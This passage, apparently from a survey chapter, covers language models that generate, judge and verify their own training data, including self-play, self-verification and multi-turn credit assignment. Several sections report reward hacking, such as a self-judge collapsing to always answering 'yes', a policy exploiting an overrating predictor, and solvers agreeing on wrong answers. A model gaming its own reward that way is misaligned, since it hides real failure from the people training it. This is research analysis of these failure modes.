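*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses a method similar to STaR, but replaces the stored answers with the model's own verdict. Qwen3 models wrote eight solutions to each of tens of thousands of questions in maths, science and programming. The same model then checked each solution in three ways. For a cycle-consistency check, it tried to work out the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question. It then checked the facts and logic, and finally the correctness of the answer. The model ran each check five times and rejected any solution that failed once. The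 researchers fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (maths) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The average gains are 8.4 points in maths, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's abstract gives figures about twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests in each field. Qwen3-8B gained between 2.7 and 5.0 points per field. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also improved on average, though it got slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

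The improvement in programming depended on checking the solutions, as training on unfiltered ones made the model worse. The form of the check also mattered. In maths, simply asking the model five times whether a solution was correct produced an average gain of 4.9 points instead of 8.4.

Requiring unanimous votes helps most against random errors. If a check passes a wrong solution half the time and the votes are independent, only about 3% of such solutions survive five votes. If the model consistently treats a false formula as correct, though, a solution that uses it will probably pass all five votes.

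Lee and Liang filtered the solutions before training, so training could not affect the checks. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, had Command R7B judge its own responses throughout reinforcement learning, which is riskier. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the reward was based on the share of questions that Command R7B said its response satisfied. After 400 steps, Command R7B's score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required words.

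Since one set of parameters produced both the responses and the verdicts, training could raise the reward by improving the responses or by making "yes" more likely. The researchers call the second outcome always-yes collapse. When they used the starting model as a fixed judge instead, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, so training on its verdicts neither harmed nor improved the model.

To stabilise the training, Dash and colleagues gave the model labelled examples of correct checking, trained it on its own more confident verdicts, and penalised "yes" votes on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole. With eight votes on each question, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Training with an outside judge, GPT-OSS-20B, still scored higher, reaching 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. The stabilised version depends on the labelled examples, so it doesn't rely entirely on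 the model's own judgement.

Small models may be worse than larger ones at judging their own work. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems the models had written. Over three rounds, rewards based on majority votes raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 52.6%, while a rival method based on the model's own grades lowered it to 32.7%. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 2.6 points with the rival method. The two methods also used different update rules, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference between them.

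### Tasks that contain their own answers

Hiding part of a text creates a task whose answer can be checked against the original. For *Golden Goose* (2026), a language model removed important reasoning steps from textbooks and other sources and wrote plausible wrong alternatives. The model being trained has to choose the original step from the list. This produced more than 700,000 multiple-choice tasks in maths, programming and science, and the same procedure worked on web pages about cybersecurity, a field with no existing RLVR data. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) prepares a model for ordinary training on final answers by having it restore missing formulas and put shuffled steps back in order. In all these tasks, the answer comes from the source text rather than the model's opinion, so the check is only as reliable as the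 text.

Hiding part of a text can also produce a reward for writing tasks, which have no single right answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, a method based on a party game. The model plays all five players, who each summarise the same report or write a story from the same prompt. One player, the spy, sees a version with 20% of the text missing. The players then read all five outputs and vote on who the spy is. The software assigned the roles, so it can check every vote.

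Correct votes earn a reward, and so does writing that avoids suspicion. The spy's reward for writing is

−β × (votes for the spy − average votes for the other players),

and each of the others receives

(β / 4) × (votes for the spy − average votes for the others) − λ × (own votes − average votes for the others).

Suppose β and λ are both 1, the spy gets three votes, and two other players get one each. The four players other than the spy average 0.5 votes. The spy receives a reward of −2.5, the two players with one vote receive 0.125 each, and the two with none receive 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero.

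Ten doctoral students compared stories from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's stories on 80% of prompts from one collection and 85% from another. SpyRL did about as well as training with GPT-4o as a judge, which cost about $900 in judging fees. A version of the game with maths problems raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 79.5%.

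Despite the method's name, only part of the reward is verifiable. The software can check who the spy is, but the writers' rewards depend on the votes, which are the model's own judgements. In 100 games of each kind, GPT-4o tended to rank outputs lower when they had attracted more votes, so the votes were a reasonable proxy for poor quality. But the game mainly penalises signs of missing information, and what the model learns from it depends on the task. After training on the maths game, the model wrote worse stories, winning only 40.9% of comparisons with its untrained version.

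### Predicted rewards with occasional real tests

In some fields a real test exists but costs too much to run on every rollout. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to suggest changes to how other language models are trained. Testing one suggestion means training a model, which can take 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The researchers estimate that testing every suggestion in a typical reinforcement learning run would cost more than $16 million.

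The researchers instead used a prediction as the reward. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read the records of 100 real experiments and estimated how much each new suggestion would help. Three times during training, the researchers ran real experiments on the suggestions GPT-6 Sol rated highest at that point, 100 more in total, and added the results to its records. Its parameters never changed.

They then tested the policy's suggestions for standard language models with real training runs, measuring the improvement in thousandths of a bit per byte of text predicted. Before the policy's training, its suggestions made the models worse by 7.9 on average. Afterwards, its suggestions improved the models by 17.1, compared with 6.5 for suggestions from GPT-6 Sol itself. Even so, 39% of the trained policy's suggestions made the models worse.

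The real tests mattered because training changed what the policy suggested. With only the original 100 records, the predictor at first ranked 72% of pairs of suggestions correctly. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the policy had learned to make suggestions that the predictor overrated. In one case, the predictor scored a harmful change to an optimiser highly, and the change spread from 30% to 79% of the suggestions for that family of models. With regular real tests, its share fell to 8%, and the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128.

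Testing the suggestions that the predictor rated highest gave a final improvement of 17.1, compared with 10.8 when the researchers tested a random selection. Training is about to reinforce the highest-rated suggestions, so errors in their ratings do the most damage.

### When self-judgement adds information

A model's judgement is useful for training when it favours right answers more than the model's ordinary output does, and when its mistakes don't all push in the same direction. Agreement among a model's answers to maths problems often meets both conditions. Confidence is less dependable. Wilson and colleagues calculated the update from rewarding answers the model was sure of, after removing the effect of length. The cosine between this update and the true one was at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. A preference for confident answers applies to every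 problem, including those where the model is confidently wrong, so its errors accumulate.

More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, and a judge that shares parameters with the policy can become more lenient during training. Keeping the judge fixed prevents this growing leniency, but correcting consistent mistakes requires outside evidence. A small amount is sometimes enough, and Shafayat and colleagues used a validation set of only about 170 problems to decide when to stop training. *JURY-RL* uses outside evidence more directly. It selects a candidate answer from the model's votes, then uses a formal proof check to determine whether that answer is rewarded.

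## Models that write their own training problems

Majority votes and self-checking can replace the answer key, but people still have to supply the questions, and a model runs out of useful ones as it improves. In self-play, the model writes new problems in one role, the proposer, and tries to solve them in another, the solver. The name comes from programs such as AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves. The rules of Go determine who won each game, but a problem the model invents comes without a known answer and may not have one.

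### The proposer and solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets the answers by running code. One language model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a few tasks from earlier rounds and writes a different one, made up of a short Python program and an input. For example, the program might sort the list 7, 3, 5 and return the second number. The software runs the program twice and rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output, here 5, becomes the answer key. As solver, the model then reads the program and the input and predicts the output several times. The software compares each prediction with the answer key, and training updates the model in both roles.

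Two other types of task use the same parts. In one, the solver sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In the other, it sees a description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and must write a program that also works for the hidden half. The process started from one program, which returned its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s over several attempts:

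reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver always or never solves therefore earns nothing. Among the rest, harder tasks earn more. With eight attempts, a task solved once is worth 0.875 and a task solved four times is worth 0.5. Extremely hard tasks still pay badly, because the solver will usually fail every attempt. If the solver's true probability of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

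(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts, this is 0.13 when p is 2%, 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.10 when p is 90%. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate in the same system. Final accuracy fell by 2%, even though GRPO's updates are largest for problems with that success rate.

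### Results from 2025 and later systems

Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on maths tests from 23.9 to 39.1 and on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6, although the model had practised only on its own programs. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

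Part of this success may be due to the choice of models. The same method raised the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B to 46.8, almost the same score as the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used human-written maths problems. Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards, so their gains are weaker evidence that the self-written problems were good.

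Training the proposer also mattered less than showing it earlier tasks. The 7B model's score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and to 43.8 when they instead stopped giving the proposer earlier tasks as examples. Chae and colleagues later ran pass@k tests on the trained models and found the usual pattern of sharpening, though the original models' lead at many attempts was not statistically significant.

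Other researchers soon extended the loop. *R-Zero* (2025) replaced the code executor with the solver's majority answer as the answer key. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them. Continuing to plant new bugs worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that fresh problems are useful in themselves. In *SPADE* (2026), the model writes whole executable environments to practise in.

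### What keeps the loop stable

Self-play often collapses, and most attempts to prevent this have changed the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the rewards matter less than what they call the data gate, the filter that decides which of the proposer's tasks enter the training data. In Absolute Zero, the gate is the step that runs each program twice.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of Python programs it had written. A gate allowed a task into the training data only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the training data included any task that the software could parse.

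Each role had two possible rewards. The solver received either 1 for matching the true output or the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer (a self-consistency reward). The proposer received 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had given. Unlike the reward in Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward was 1 for tasks the solver never solved.

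Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations of the three choices, each of which has two options. They also repeated the experiment on a controlled counterpart of the Python task, described below.

| Proposer's tasks scored against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Matching true output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
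| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | Matching true output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Matching true output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On the Python task, the model learned in every run with the gate, even when neither reward used the true output. All the runs without it ended below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model. The same difference appeared on tests of finding inputs and writing code.

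The runs without the gate failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement came to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to the maximum while their accuracy was close to zero. When solvers were instead rewarded for predicting the true output, the proposer began to write programs with no single true output. For example, Python may print the elements of a set in a different order each time, so the answer key records only one of several possible outputs, and a solver can't learn to predict it.

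The twin task rules out that second problem. It uses a tiny language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two whole-number variables. Every expression that works gives exactly one whole number. The model had not seen this language in pretraining, and the gate only had to reject expressions that failed, such as those that divided by zero. Without the gate, the solvers rewarded for agreement got worse again, but those rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting performance. So the quirks of Python are responsible for the second problem but not for the false agreement.

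### A truth-checked proposer and a leaky gate

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts, the Python run surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer's tasks were scored against the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer scored this way writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree, whether or not the shared answer is right. With the gate on, a run with the same two rewards reached 0.67.

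The evidence for this paradox is a comparison of two training curves, and nobody has tested the explanation separately. A truth-checked proposer also doesn't always leave the model worse off. On the twin task, the run with one ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the run without.

The researchers also tried gates that let in a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. In these runs, neither reward used the true output.

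| Share of failed programs let in | Accuracy on predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

Problems were visible in the training data long before accuracy fell. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The damage took longer to show on a broader set of tests. At a 40% leak, the model could no longer predict outputs, but its average on those tests was still 0.329, slightly above its starting level.

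A gate that admits every valid task and 40% of the invalid ones has a J of 0.6. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a checker with random errors and a J of 0.6 would only slow learning. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since bad tasks change the model, which then proposes worse tasks. The comparison is loose because the theory concerns errors in the reward on a fixed set of problems, and the solver's reward in these runs was not based on correctness.

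In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy was 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, in which a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm. Chance differences between runs may partly explain the discrepancy.

### How far the result generalises

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The second claim fails on their own twin task, where solvers rewarded for the true output did not collapse without the gate. They reply that a language with unambiguous outputs serves the same purpose as the gate. That is reasonable, but it means that stability depends on whether each task has a definite answer, and a gate is only one way to ensure that.

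The twin results are also imprecise, because each score comes from 150 test questions and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are clearly real. The gains with the gate, from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63, are about as large as the margin, and the ungated run that ended at 0.58 can't be distinguished from the gated runs.

The first half of the conclusion conflicts with the majority-vote experiments of Shafayat and colleagues. Their training problems were established maths problems with known answers, so they would presumably have passed any reasonable gate, and training on agreement still collapsed. Pu and colleagues used one small model, short programs and at most 700 steps. The majority may usually be right about a short program's output, or the runs may have been too short for a collapse.

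A gate also can't make the proposer generate original problems. Late in the strictest runs, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training data. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks were coming in, then more slowly as the model trained on stored ones, and stopped rising after about step 440. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

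### Tasks for agents that use tools

Predicting an output takes one reply, but an agent that books a trip or sorts out a shared bill has to act many times. A proposer that has only read a description of the apps can't know which requests are possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer first explores the environment, then declares a task and carries it out. After each meaningful step it saves a snapshot of what has changed, and the final snapshot becomes the test of success. Tasks made this way are achievable because the proposer has already completed them.

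The software then resets the environment, and the solver receives only the task description. Its reward is 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise, its reward is the share of intermediate snapshots it reached, so a group of failed attempts can still produce an update. The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time, with bonuses for declaring more steps and using more kinds of action. A simple filter removes tasks that have redundant steps or that mention an app or object the proposer never used.

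The researchers tested the method in ALFWorld (a household described in text), ScienceWorld (a similar simulation of science experiments) and AppWorld (a set of simulated phone and web apps). They used a model with four billion parameters for the first two and one with 30 billion for AppWorld. Self-Challenging, an earlier method in the table, never trains its proposer.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
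|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, adapted to agents | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-written tasks still worked better on every benchmark. The gap was 10.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on ScienceWorld, but only 3.0 on AppWorld, which is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model. Combining self-play with human-written tasks worked best, but the combined runs did 200 steps of self-play first, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

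Exploration and partial credit for intermediate steps both raised the success rate on AppWorld. The rate was 29.5% with a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring, 45.8% with exploration, and 59.7% when the intermediate steps were added. The steps helped most on the most complicated tasks.

Writing tasks for AppWorld took its designers five months, so self-play could save a good deal of work. But people still built the simulated apps, made them resettable and wrote the rules for comparing two states.

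### Whether the problems stay new and hard

The evidence on difficulty is fairly encouraging. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 questions from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and found that later questions had lower success rates. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in an improved version of R-Zero. The first-round solver answered 55.0% of first-round questions correctly but only 41.0% of fifth-round questions.

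Repetition is a bigger problem. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but not those that repeat questions from earlier rounds. The penalty fell during training, but when Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with those from earlier rounds, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. The proposer also changed the wording of questions while keeping the method of solution, so that a puzzle about chickens and rabbits became one about cars and wheels. The average maths score of a four-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five.

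R-Diverse keeps a memory of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To catch questions that differ only in wording, another model turns each question into a short program, and R-Diverse compares the programs. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget them. With these changes, the maths score rose in every round and reached 52.6. Removing the memory penalty lowered the score by about three points, and removing the program comparison lowered it by about two. Even so, 53% of the last round's questions were repeats, and the five rounds amounted to only 75 training steps for the solver.

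Longer runs can go wrong even with an exact checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems with a seven-billion-parameter prover. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of these required proving that at least one of several things was true, compared with under 10% of the original problems. The prover could prove many of these statements and trained on more problems than before, but it solved fewer of the original ones.

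The remedy was to multiply the difficulty reward by a quality score. A fixed copy of the model scored each new problem on its clarity and its relevance to the unsolved one. This kept the problems simple. The projected long-run share of solved problems rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that the projections varied by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved problems mattered more. Without them and the quality score, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

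Freezing the proposer also prevented the drift, but the solver soon learned to solve every problem the frozen proposer could write. Training the proposer added little in Absolute Zero, perhaps because the runs were too short for the solver to master everything an untrained proposer could write. The solver can also keep the proposer from learning. Under one common update rule, the solver's answers became so uniform that it solved nearly every problem either every time or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward.

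The full method eventually solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The small prover also outperformed a version with 671 billion parameters. That comparison was uneven, in the small model's favour, because it had trained on these problems for millions of attempts, while the large one had four tries at each.

### Flawed problems that look useful

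Without an exact checker, a search for problems of middling difficulty can favour faulty ones. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, start from templates for grade-school maths problems and have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite them during training. It can move a problem to a new setting, add an irrelevant sentence, or change the mathematics and work out the new answer itself. An archive holds problems for each setting, such as professional life or the environment, and a new problem replaces an old one only if it has a higher value of

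learnability = p × (1 − p),

where p is the model's success rate. This is highest at 50%. Keeping a place for every setting preserves variety, and the researchers regularly put some of the original problems back so that errors don't build up.

With the rewriting, accuracy on a slightly harder set of grade-school problems rose from 77.4% to 83.7%, while training on the original templates alone lowered it to 63.4%. The 1.6-point gain on MATH-500 was within the margin of error.

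However, GPT-5-mini classified 43.7% of the rewritten problems as invalid when the untrained model used all three kinds of rewriting, and 36.6% when the trained model did. One of the paper's examples is ambiguous. A fog bank crosses a city while its speed "decreases uniformly" to half the starting value. The stored answer of 384 minutes is right if the speed falls steadily over time, but if it falls steadily over distance, the answer is about 399 minutes.

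Problems with high learnability were less likely to be invalid before training, so the score worked as a rough filter, but after training they were more likely to be invalid. A strong solver gets most valid grade-school problems right every time, which gives them a learnability near zero, while an ambiguous problem can still draw different answers and so appear ideally difficult. Röpke and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at solving problems but had never been trained to write them, and they recommend training both skills.

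Other systems check more carefully whether a problem is worth learning from. *SWE-growth* (2026) favours planted bugs that a stronger teacher can fix but the student can't yet, which helps separate hard bugs from impossible ones. It scored 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, which was 2.8 points higher than self-play without a teacher. SPADE compares the solver's results with and without a hint. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gets its answers from conventional optimisation software and draws 20% of each round's problems from earlier rounds so that old types of problem keep appearing.

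*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the number of proved theorems can in principle grow exponentially. The proof assumes that theorems form a well-connected network in which each new conjecture is a short step from a known result. The paper also proposes a diversity measure to steer the proposer away from needlessly complicated statements.

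None of this carries over easily to essays, advice or other work without a definite answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a proposer in these fields has no success rate to judge difficulty by, and that it tends to write tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

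## Objectives that span many turns

Many tasks take more than one reply. A user may not explain what they want until the third message, and a search agent may call its tools dozens of times before it answers. The benefit of a good reply in a conversation may only appear several messages later. When a long tool-using task produces its result at the end, training requires a way to identify which of the many steps led to it.

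### Why a model answers when it should ask

Preference training usually scores each reply by itself. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the model can either guess one and answer or ask which one the user meant. Under this scoring, a guess gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.5, while a question gets 0 because it contains no answer. The model therefore learns to guess.

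Now suppose training scores the whole conversation, subtracting 0.1 for the time a question takes and 0.4 for the time a user spends correcting a wrong answer. Asking earns 0.9, while guessing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. But with these penalties, the model should still answer without asking when its chance of misunderstanding is below 25%.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, turned this idea into a training method. The reward for a reply is the expected score of the whole conversation:

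reward(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + continuation) over possible continuations.

To estimate the average, a second language model plays the user. It knows the user's goal, which the assistant can't see, and its instructions are to start with vague requests, state preferences and occasionally make mistakes. The software continues the conversation for up to two more turns, three times for each reply, and averages the scores. The score has three parts:

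R = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1).

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. Interactivity is a judging model's rating between 0 and 1. The last term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. In the coding and maths tasks, the penalty per token (λ) was 0.0005, so the total penalty reached its maximum at 2,000 tokens.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave a program that also removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another first asked about the user's preferences. A helpfulness judge rated the program higher. A correctness test gave both replies zero, since the program was wrong and the other reply contained none. The conversation-level reward was much higher for the question, which led to a program that passed every test.

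The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The best version overall reached 16.5% accuracy in maths and a 13.0% pass rate for programs, compared with 12.5% and 11.0% for the same base model prompted to ask questions. The paper's reported 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative, so it amounts to a few points on low starting scores. Its 46.3% improvement in interactivity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge's rating of interactivity was part of the training reward.

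The user study is more convincing. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the prompted version. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model.

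However, CollabLLM had not fully learned when to ask. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Some participants in the user study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### The gap between single-turn and multi-turn ability

A model may also answer a clear request worse because it comes late in a conversation. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to isolate this effect. They took requests from a standard chat test and put up to seven related exchanges before each one. The final request still made sense by itself, so a model could answer it both with and without the earlier conversation. A judging model compared the two answers. A score of 50% means the judge preferred each equally often,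 and a lower score means the conversation made the answers worse.

| Model | Preference for the answer given in conversation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Larger or generally stronger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. In Graf and colleagues' test, GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so the scores don't include the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes. The test also can't measure whether a model asks questions when it should, since every final request was complete.

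The researchers then made training conversations without simulating a user. They started from a real request and had GPT-4.1 write related questions or paraphrases of the request, each independently of the others. They used these as the earlier turns, added replies from existing models, and put the original request last. This avoids the risk that a simulated conversation drifts off topic.

Fine-tuning an Olmo 3 model on 10,000 such conversations raised its benchmark score from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered its score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 81.3% to 76.7% and its score on a test of general knowledge from 66.7% to 61.4%. Preference training on pairs of replies avoided most of this damage. Adding 10,000 conversations to the usual preference data raised the benchmark score from 35.0% to 41.2%, while the other two scores moved by about a point or less. A mixture of 20,000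 conversations, some generated by a model talking to itself, raised the benchmark score to 44.2%, which is still below 50%.

### Credit for each step of a long task

Plain GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, however long the task, which is a problem for agents that use tools. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, Zhang (2026) notes that these agents often take 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, training penalises dozens of sensible later steps as heavily as the mistake.

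Working out which turns deserve credit is called credit assignment. It is easiest when a checker can score the work after every turn, for example by running a program's tests. Even then, a turn's score isn't the same as the credit it deserves. Suppose an agent revises a program over four turns, and the checker scores the successive versions 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Turn | Score | Change since the previous turn | Gain over the best earlier score |
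|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Crediting each turn with its score gives turn 3 a credit of 0.5 even though it made the program worse. Comparing that score with other rollouts doesn't remove the error. If the others average 0.3 at that point, turn 3 receives a positive advantage for work done at turn 2. Crediting each turn with the change in score fixes this, but it gives turn 4 an extra 0.1 for undoing the damage from turn 3. Crediting a turn only for improvement over the best earlier score removes that extra 0.1.

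*TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) starts from the last column and adds two corrections. Turn 3 may have lowered the score while preparing for turn 4, as when a programmer reorganises code before fixing it. TCPO therefore compares the best score after turn 3 (1.0) with the best later scores of other rollouts that also failed to improve at turn 3. If those average 0.7, turn 3 gets 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3.

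That figure may credit turn 3 for a repair due only to turn 4. For the turns to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the software therefore returns to the same point and samples eight alternative replies. If these score 0.4 on average, turn 3 earns 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 instead. The method also penalises a turn that breaks an already successful solution and rewards one that preserves it.

Liao and colleagues added these parts one at a time on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Success here means that at least one of eight rollouts reached a correct answer at some turn.

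| Credit for each turn | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the whole rollout | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Score | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change in score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Gain over best earlier score, with rules for solved tasks | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus later results | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Full method | 65.2% | 32.2% |

Crediting each turn with the change in score instead of the score itself made almost no difference. The larger improvement came from comparing each turn's score with the best earlier one and handling solved tasks separately. The full method took only 3% to 5% longer to train than a version without the alternative replies. But it needs a checker score at every turn, and the measure of success assumes that a checker will also be available when the agent is in use, to stop it at a correct answer.

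### Credit without a score at every turn

A search agent usually has no checker for its intermediate steps. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the known answer to each training question. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of that answer given everything the agent has found so far. Useful evidence raises that probability.

The method turns this probability into a gap d, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for a tool call is

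log(d before the call / d after the call).

Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A fall from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits for a rollout add up to log(first gap / last gap), so an agent can't increase the total by adding useless searches. Tao and colleagues average the credit over the current call and the next two, because a search may find a link whose value appears only when the agent opens it. This weakens the protection against useless searches. They also keep the ordinary reward for the final answer.

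They tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of web documents. The score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 7.2% to 35.6%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter one from 8.4% to 42.6%. Plain GRPO reached 30.0% and 36.4%, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general and about six points from the turn-level credit. When the researchers spread credit over too many later turns, the smaller model scored 28.9%, slightly worse than with GRPO. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs. The method suits short, known answers much better than tasks such as writing a report.

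Another approach needs only the final result. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that provided important evidence. Cited turns in successful rollouts get extra credit. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the software compares citations across the rollouts for the same question. It treats two turns as matching if their searches return largely the same documents. If several successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, its credit increases further. If failed rollouts cite it too, the extra credit disappears. A turn gets a larger penalty if failed rollouts cite it repeatedly and no successful ones do.

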